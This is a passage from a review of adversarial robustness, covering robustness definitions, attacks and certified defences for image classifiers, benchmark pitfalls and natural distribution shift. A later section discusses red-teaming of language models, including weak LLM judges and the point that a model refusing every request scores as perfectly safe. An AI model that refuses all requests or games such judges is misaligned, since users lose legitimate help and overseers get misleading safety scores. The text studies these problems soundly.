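Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, defend the comparison of predictions with predictions. They treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties and prove how the two combine. If a classifier has accuracy $\alpha$, a random change alters the true label in a share $\beta$ of cases, and it alters the prediction in a share $\gamma$, then

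$$\text{accuracy after the change} \;\ge\; \alpha - \beta - \gamma$$

If a system is 95% accurate, and small input changes alter 2% of the true labels and 4% of the predictions, at least 89% of its answers are still right. Stability is useful when reported as a separate figure alongside accuracy and label changes, but $\gamma$ alone is not enough to call a system robust.

Official definitions can leave unclear whether a robust classifier must be consistent or correct. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 describes a robust classifier as one that consistently classifies known inputs and inputs within a certain range. The survey explains this as classifying both kinds of input correctly. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since the constant classifier is perfectly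 consistent and is right only half the time.

### Labels, scores and Lipschitz bounds

Most classifiers compute a score or probability for each class and report the class with the highest one. A definition can therefore limit the movement of the scores instead of the label. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare the options. What they call classification robustness requires the right label throughout the ball. Standard robustness requires the scores $f$ to move by no more than a fixed amount $\delta$, which here is a limit on the output and not a change to the input:

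$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

Lipschitz robustness ties the permitted movement to the size of the change:

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

The Lipschitz version is stricter. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the scores can move by at most 0.6 at the edge of the ball, so the model also has standard robustness with $\delta = 0.6$. But a change of 0.01 can move them by at most 0.02, whereas standard robustness would allow 0.6.

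A small input change can satisfy a limit on labels but violate a limit on scores, or the reverse. Suppose a network gives a badly written digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change raises that to 91%, the label stays the same but the network has become confident for no good reason. If the change lowers it to 49%, the score has barely changed but the label flips to 9. Casadio and colleagues consider only the first change a problem, and they advise against label-based definitions where possible. Their advice suits a system that passes its probabilities on to someone, but a machine that sorts letters by label alone will misdirect the letter only in the second case.

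They also trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, then used a program called Marabou to try to prove each property for 200 images from each set. In networks trained for standard robustness, Marabou proved that property for 65.8% of the clothing images and 24% of the signs. Training for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property, raised those figures to 100% and 97%, although Marabou could not prove Lipschitz robustness itself for any image in these networks.

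These definitions are all local, because each covers only the ball around one named input. A global definition covers every possible input, but it is nearly useless for labels. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that two regions with different labels would need a strip between them where either label was acceptable, and that only very artificial functions meet this requirement. In the temperature example, every classifier that uses both labels has a cut-off somewhere, and an attacker can push an input across it.

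A Lipschitz bound can hold globally because it allows scores to change gradually between classes. It also yields a guarantee for individual inputs, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, calls a certificate. If no class's score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a lead of $m$ over the runner-up cannot disappear within a distance of $m/(2L)$. With $L = 1$, for example, a lead of 0.6 guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.3. The guaranteed distance shrinks near a boundary, as it should, because the lead is smaller there.

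Limits on outputs are also the natural choice for systems without classes. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses one for a flight controller, but limitations in the verifier Marabou restricted the check to balls around the training points rather than the whole input space.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training often lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, it cut accuracy on unaltered traffic signs from 92.4% to 83.5%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and fitted a curve on which the $\ell_\infty$ distance that measures robustness falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

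Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict can be built into the data. They construct a task with two labels, −1 and +1, in which one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. A large number $d$ of weak features each follow a bell curve whose centre is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, any single one barely predicts the label, but their average is about 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a typical error of 0.01. The sign of that average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so it is more accurate than the strong feature.

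An attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is either −1 or +1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack, while one that uses only the weak features falls from over 99% to under 1%.

No cleverer mixture escapes. If the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, the theorem says that

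$$\text{standard accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is now an error rate. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% standard accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. To see why, consider the 5% of inputs on which the strong feature is misleading. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs must get at least four-fifths of these right, and it can do so only by letting the weak features overrule the strong one. The attacker takes an ordinary input and shifts its weak features until it looks exactly like one of the misleading cases. The classifier overrules the strong feature again, and this time it is wrong.

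The theorem is correct, and more data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Its implications for real systems are less clear. Diochnos and colleagues point out that results of this kind use the corrupted-instance definition. After the attack, the most likely label for the altered numbers is the opposite one, so if the true label means the most likely label for the numbers at hand, the most accurate classifier makes no new mistake. Whether the conflict is real then depends on the thermometer question. If the 10,000 weak features are a patient's sensor readings and someone has tampered with the sensors, the conflict is real because the patient is as ill as before.

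The effect is also less uniform on real data than in the theorem. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy with few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it with many.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training objective. Write $p(y|x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ given $x$, $p_\theta$ for the model's estimate, and KL for a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In these terms, Madry and colleagues minimise

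$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

which compares the truth at $x$ with the model's estimate at $x'$. Suppose the true chance that a blurry animal is a horse is 60% at one point and 50% at a point nearby. A model that reports exactly those figures has a positive error on this objective, so the truth itself is not optimal. Pang and colleagues replace the first term with the truth at the altered point:

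$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The true probabilities now have zero error, and the built-in conflict disappears. This is the same change as moving from the corrupted-instance definition to the error-region definition, but applied to probabilities instead of labels.

Nobody knows $p(y|x')$ for real images, so they could not minimise the new error directly. They proved that if the gap is measured with a proper distance instead of KL, the new error is always within a constant of the old one, so they kept the old objective and replaced KL with squared error. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61% on unaltered images and from 60.73% to 61.04% under attack. That is a good result for such a small change, but it is indirect evidence for the new definition, because the models were never trained on it.

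They also concede that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited. They did not revise the test, arguing that the most likely label doesn't change inside the ball. It does change in Tsipras and colleagues' task, so the redefinition removes one source of the conflict but doesn't refute the theorem.

Another reply is that the ball is the wrong size. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows that if few inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary between classes, the most accurate classifier is also nearly the most robust. But it also gives cases in which an $\varepsilon$ even slightly too large makes the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half the data. In a simpler case, half the inputs are at 0 with label 0, half are at 0.25 with label 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The ball around each point contains the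 other point, so a classifier that assigns the correct label throughout one point's ball must mislabel every input at the other point. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore 50%, and a classifier that is always right on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of 0%. With $\varepsilon = 0.12$, a cut-off halfway between the points gives 100% for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

One proposal is to let the radius vary. Each training example gets a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. In this example, the largest allowed radius is 0.125. The scheme removes the contradiction, but the evidence for it is a proof about one simple method, which copies the label of the nearest example, and some experiments on synthetic data. It also has two drawbacks. A single mislabelled neighbour would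 shrink a ball to almost nothing, and attackers don't limit their changes to suit the data. If tampering can shift a reading by 0.3, a guarantee up to 0.125 leaves most of that range uncovered, even if no classifier could have done better.

### When the right answer should change

Fixed balls cause a second kind of error, which is easy to overlook because it helps a classifier pass the usual test. Suppose a classifier learns to answer 1 for every temperature above −0.3. The perfect classifier fails the corrupted-instance test at $x = 0.1$, but this one passes because it answers 1 all the way down to −0.2, missing a change in the correct answer.

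In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary networks were too insensitive to relevant changes as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity. They attributed this partly to the standard loss used in training.

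Adversarial training can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes attacks that stay inside the norm ball and change the true label but not the prediction. Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to these than undefended classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) treats excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity as a trade-off.

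A model that ignores a relevant change inside the norm ball scores higher on robust accuracy, and neither that score nor its accuracy on unaltered images reveals the error. This is a more serious objection to the norm ball than the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which shows up in ordinary testing.

### Images in the ball that mislead people

The objection matters only if balls of the usual size contain images whose correct label has changed, and on CIFAR-10 some do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a record at the time. Under attack, it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those altered images.

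An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect added an object of the wrong class.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%. The researchers also trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which also levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Under the corrupted-instance definition, then, it may be impossible for a model to score 100% on this test, and one that did would have to disagree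 with people about what some of the pictures show.

The 90% figure is rough because it comes from only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. The images were only 32 pixels across, and the attacks targeted one model. Nobody searched the balls for the images that would fool people most, so the true worst-case score for humans could be lower. However, other researchers have fooled people with small changes to larger photographs, and the paper cites a 2023 finding that such changes work better when they come from attacking a robustly trained network. This fits the 727 images, because if a model relies on the same features people do, an attack can fool it mainly by changing those features.

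The ceiling also explains only some of the model's errors. About 72% of the images it misclassified were still valid. Excluding the invalid ones raises its score to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus on that remaining gap. Their claim that the changes that fool networks do not fool humans is too strong, given the 727 images, but fair for the typical network. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a network assigned a given class at least 90% confidence, then estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. They found about 3,060 directions out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly the whole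 space, every image of a truck is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had far more than natural photographs do.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The network's set includes every image it classifies as a cat, while the human set contains only natural photographs, although people also recognise cats in drawings and through a good deal of static. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that faulty test images account for most of the failures.

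Bartoldson and colleagues suggest dropping invalid images from the benchmark and looking for attacks that leave the original label correct. Either change brings the test closer to the error-region definition, but someone has to judge what the altered images show, and do so again for each new model, because attacking it will produce a different set of images.

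## Measuring the worst case: attacks and proofs

Once the definition and budget are agreed, measuring robustness requires finding out whether any image in the ball fools the model. A CIFAR-10 ball of the usual size contains about $10^{3780}$ images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

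Testers instead approach the answer from two sides. An attack is a program that searches the ball for an image the model gets wrong. If it finds one, that settles the matter for that photograph, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and check. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed it. A proof has the opposite weakness. When it succeeds, no image in the ball changes the label, but when it fails, the model may be robust anyway. For any one model and budget,

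$$A_{\text{proof}} \;\le\; A_{\text{true}} \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}$$

where $A_{\text{true}}$ is the real robust accuracy, $A_{\text{proof}}$ is the share of test images with a correct label and a proof, and $A_{\text{attack}}$ is the share that the model still gets right after the attack. Better attacks can only lower the upper figure, and better proofs can only raise the lower one.

In the software guide that Croce and colleagues publish with their benchmark, a model labels 46 of 50 test images correctly. The same model labels 29 of the 50 correctly (58%) under a simple attack and 26 (52%) under a more accurate one.

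The gap between the upper and lower bounds can be large. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built an ImageNet classifier and proved that 49% of its labels were correct and would stay correct under any change with an $\ell_2$ size below 0.5. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 67%, which is also an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. The true figure therefore lies between 49% and 67%. With a limit of 1.0, the range for their best model was 37% to 57%, and with a limit of 3.0 it was 12% to 44%. They ran the proofs on only 500 images, which adds a sampling error of about 4 points either way to the 49%.

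### Defences that failed when others tested them

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and a weak attack makes the defence look good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model, but none came with a proof. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's loss. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the model. Standard attacks failed to find those images, so the models looked robust.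 Using attacks designed to work around this problem, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Used on their own, the six fell to an accuracy of 9% or less, and four of them fell to zero. Madry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that left the gradient usable, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

Their paper lists five warning signs that an attack failed because it was faulty rather than because the defence was sound. One sign is that accuracy stays above zero when the attacker's budget is unlimited. Such an attacker can replace the whole picture, so a working attack would reduce accuracy to zero. Other researchers soon began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list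 misses some cases and can't serve as a conclusive test.

The usual remedy is adaptive evaluation, testing a defence with attacks designed against that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested adaptively. Most of the defences turned out to add no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

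Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't imply that every published defence would fail. But they reported on every defence they picked, and they needed no new technical tools to attack them. The original testers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

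Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. This makes it hard to compare a hundred models. The quality of a test also depends on the tester's skill and patience, and a tester with a paper to publish may have less reason to be thorough.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a program that runs four different attacks and adjusts their settings automatically. Poorly chosen settings, such as the size of each step, are a common reason that standard attacks make a model look more robust than it is. Three of the four attacks use the model's internal workings, and the other uses only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

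Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. This is perhaps stronger evidence of a general problem than the thirteen broken defences, because it covers far more models and the attacks weren't tailored to any of them. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

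RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack its standard test. Its organisers run the test themselves instead of accepting developers' figures. They also exclude three kinds of model on which automatic attacks tend to fail even when the model isn't robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. They argue that the robustness of the remaining models can mostly be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks. This doesn't really contradict Tramèr and colleagues, whose claim was about defences of every kind. But the leaderboard ranks only models that an automatic test can handle, so a good defence of an excluded type would not appear on it.

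Developers may also tune their models, deliberately or not, to do well against AutoAttack in particular. RobustBench therefore accepts results from outside attacks, and its software flags models whose AutoAttack score looks unreliable.

### The best score and what it omits

The current record depends on which attacks count. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track, where the budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The top model, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. The model list in RobustBench's software gives it 73.10%, which moves it to second, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 73.71%. The most likely explanation is that an outside attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, because the list gives several older models the lowest accuracy that any test has produced. If so, the best score is 73.71%.

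An undefended network on the same list correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered images but 0.00% under attack, so adversarial training clearly helps. But progress has been slow. The best entry from October 2020 scores 65.87%, so the gain over four years is about 8 points, and none of the 98 models is newer than 2024.

A score at one budget doesn't show how well a classifier withstands larger changes. Suppose classifier A keeps 74% accuracy at 8/255 but only 30% at 12/255, while classifier B keeps 70% and 55%. The leaderboard ranks A first, although B is the better choice for anyone whose attackers might make slightly larger changes. Plotting accuracy against a range of budgets would show the difference, but it would require many more tests and wouldn't produce a single winner.

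The score is also a poor predictor of how well a model handles other kinds of changes, as the snowflake and wood-grain attacks showed. The guide to RobustBench's software includes a test on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unusually bad case, and the guide notes that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of artificial corruptions. Still, a camera maker who chose a model from the top of the leaderboard for use on a foggy coast could get worse results than with an undefended network.

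Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leaderboard lists this accuracy, but Bunzel added a comparison with undefended models. The 98 robust models average 87.49%, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. Much of that gap exists because the robust models use older or weaker designs. For the 41 models that Bunzel could match with an undefended network of the same design, the average loss is about 8 points. MeanSparse scores 93.6%, so it misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the undefended model.

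### Proving that no attack exists

A proof of robustness would end the contest between attackers and defenders, at least inside the ball. Some programs, such as Marabou, analyze the network exactly. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks of more than about 100,000 internal units. Other methods need less computation because they overestimate what a change to the input can do at each layer. These overestimates accumulate, so the methods often fail to prove that a network is robust when it is, especially if the developers didn't train it with the proof in mind.

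Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, by voting. To classify an image $x$, a program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them, and reports the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ changes each colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

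$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

If the vote is closer, say 60% to 40%, the radius shrinks to about 0.13. At 99% to 1% it grows to about 1.16.

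The proof depends on the fact that noise hides small changes. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. The vote can therefore change only so much, whatever $f$ is. With two classes, the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even then the share of votes for the original label is at least

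$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the top class keeps at least 75% of the vote after a shift of 0.3. After a shift of 0.64 it may keep only about half, so the guarantee ends there. Proving a larger radius would require more information about $f$, because for any shift longer than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its label.

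A large $\sigma$ gives large radii, but it also obscures the image with noise. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The certificate covers only an $\ell_2$ ball. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 4/255, RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ limit for ImageNet, amounts to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1, twelve times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that other kinds of noise can give regions of other shapes, and also mentions a line of negative results about smoothing.

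A stable label can still be wrong, as with the constant classifier. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this fact to measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong label is certified. Certified accuracy excludes wrong labels, but it can only be computed on test images, where the correct labels are known. When the classifier is in use, the correct label is unknown, so a radius of 0.64 around a patient's X-ray means only that changes within that radius won't alter the diagnosis.

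The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a company that certified $g$ but installed the faster $f$ would have no guarantee. Even for $g$ the guarantee is statistical, because no one can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit, so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Classifying an image with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but the program then declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can also make it decline more often without leaving the certified ball. Missing answers hardly matter for a photo album, but they are a problem for a car that has to identify the object in front of it, and the certificate covers only wrong answers.

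Proofs and attacks have different uses. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences weren't yet competitive with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large, and RobustBench reports only upper bounds because they are usually much closer to the true value than lower bounds are. But an upper bound is unsuitable when a mistake would do serious harm, since the next attack may lower it. A hospital whose model has a certified accuracy of 49% knows less than it would like about the model's likely performance, but no attack of the same kind can lower that figure.

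### Does anyone attack this way?

Both kinds of measurement assume a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The usual threat model assumes an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and can alter every pixel, but only very slightly. Many people outside the field find this odd. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs the picture to stay recognisable to other people, but has no reason to keep each colour value within 3% of the original.

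Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint from inside the field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They accept that some sets of rules may match no real situation, but they argue that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should offer at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which the rules apply. They call a rough attempt at this the bare minimum. *Ares* (2022) reports that the problem persisted. It cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but one response was that the subject "looks futuristic". It attributes this to the unmotivating threat model and a lack of tools for studying how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

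Defenders of the norm ball can reply that it is a simple case and simple cases come first. Croce and colleagues call robustness inside the ball "necessary but not sufficient". An attacker who can change an image in any way can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails on those isn't robust. This is correct for an attacker who controls the image file. It is less clear for one who can only put a sticker on a road sign, since a camera at a changing distance and angle won't reproduce an exact pattern of pixels. For that attacker, the ball contains many images that could never occur, and a model might fail on some of those yet be safe on the road.

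The ball is also worth studying when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists defence against real attackers as only one of three common motives. Another is that worst-case tests measure a kind of progress that accuracy misses. A model can beat people on ordinary images but do no better than guessing after changes that barely affect human performance, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people.

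The second motive seems more convincing than the first. It justifies a fixed budget and an all-knowing attacker, because a scientific measurement should be the same for everyone. But then a high score is a scientific result about a network and only weak evidence that a product is secure. A buyer concerned with security would still have to describe the attacker first, as Gilmer and colleagues asked.

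### Why language models are harder to test

The argument for simple cases has become more pressing as research has moved to large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little real progress. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the re-tests of image defences, so the pessimism partly repeats their earlier view, but the four give specific reasons for it.

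A computer can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but a chatbot fails when it produces something harmful, which has no formal definition. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge the answers. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. If a defence contains a filter that resembles the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can score almost perfectly while letting them through.

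Attacks on chatbots also have no natural equivalent of the ball of allowed changes around an image. Researchers limited changes to images because a large enough change can alter the right answer. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier should say "dog". But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so there is no reason to limit what the user can type. If the developer has released the model's weights, attackers can alter the model as well. Without a bounded region, a certificate has nothing to cover, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of defences with principled foundations.

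This affects the upper bound too. Programs search for adversarial images better than people do, so AutoAttack's failure to find one is fairly informative. But Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find worse failures in language models than automated searches do. A low rate of successful attacks may therefore mean only that the testers lacked the right experts. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other teams often can't repeat a test on the same system. And a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure, so testers also have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks.

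The paper considers several replies. One is that the new problem is easier in one respect, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every answer right. But the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, some of them harmless in isolation, so it is difficult to check that a model never reveals it. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attempts, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Companies can also surround a model with filters and monitoring, which clearly benefits users but makes the system harder for outsiders to examine. That matters because image defences looked weaker once outsiders had examined them.

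They propose separating the two motives for research. A paper about real security can show that an attack causes harm without measuring the harm precisely. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should pick a small, formal problem on which researchers can measure progress, as the norm ball let them do for images. One candidate would limit how much of a sentence the attacker may change. Most researchers have avoided such limits, preferring to study realistic attackers, who don't follow any. A bounded test would at least let two teams compare their defences, but the winning team would still have to explain which real attacker would respect the bound.

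## Performance when the data change naturally

In the Thai clinics, the light was poor and the nurses' photographs differed from the ones the AI system's developers had used. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. A natural shift like the one in the clinics involves no attacker and isn't limited to a norm ball, so testers don't search for the worst case. They collect or create changed data and count how many answers the model still gets right.

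The main kinds of shift differ in what changes:

- Input shift, also called covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right label for any given input does not. A wildlife camera in a new place photographs zebras from another angle and against another background, and they are still zebras.
- Label shift: some labels become more common, while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. In winter, more of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia.
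- Subgroup shift: the mix of groups changes. A hospital opens a children's ward, so more of its patients are children.
- Model-induced shift: people react to the model and so change the data it receives. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. People who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, and the remaining patients no longer resemble the training data. Retraining on them can set off another round of reactions.

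Label shift can change how likely a classifier's answer is to be correct. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If an epidemic increases the number of cases to 500, the same classifier raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct.

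Freiesleben and Grote give the change in COVID-19's symptoms after 2020 as an example of label shift, but a change in the link between input and answer is usually called concept shift. The distinction affects how to repair the model. If only the frequency of a disease has changed, estimating the new frequency and adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough, but if the symptoms have changed, developers have to collect new labelled cases. Moving a model to a new hospital can easily cause several of these shifts at once.

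### Four measures and a coin

Write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted data. The simplest measure is $\text{acc}_2(f)$ itself. The performance drop is $\text{acc}_1(f) - \text{acc}_2(f)$. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of a list of groups, such as age bands or regions. Effective robustness, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced, is

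$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a baseline that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. Researchers fit it to many models that nobody has tried to make robust. A model with a positive $\rho$ does better on the shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

In this fictional example, three models classify patients as ill or healthy. The baseline is 1.1 times the standard accuracy minus 22 points. The shifted data are 80% adults and 20% children. Model A is right for 69% of the adults and 64% of the children, and model B is right for 80% of the adults and 50% of the children. The third model classifies each patient by a coin flip.

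| Model (fictional) | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Worst group | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 64% | +2 |
| B | 90% | 74% | 16 points | 50% | −3 |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% | +17 |

B has higher shifted accuracy than A, but A does better on the other three measures. The coin does better than both on drop and effective robustness.

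The coin scores 17 points above the baseline because the baseline is being used where it doesn't apply. The line predicts that a classifier with 50% standard accuracy will score 33% on the shifted data, which is worse than guessing. Researchers who fitted such a line would have had few models with standard accuracy near 50%. Published baselines use a curved scale that keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, but the scale alone wouldn't keep predictions above chance.

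The 2020 paper adds relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes, as a second safeguard. By the paper's standard, a technique should improve both effective and relative robustness. A technique that turned model A into the coin would not meet this standard, because it would raise effective robustness by 15 points but lower shifted accuracy by 18.

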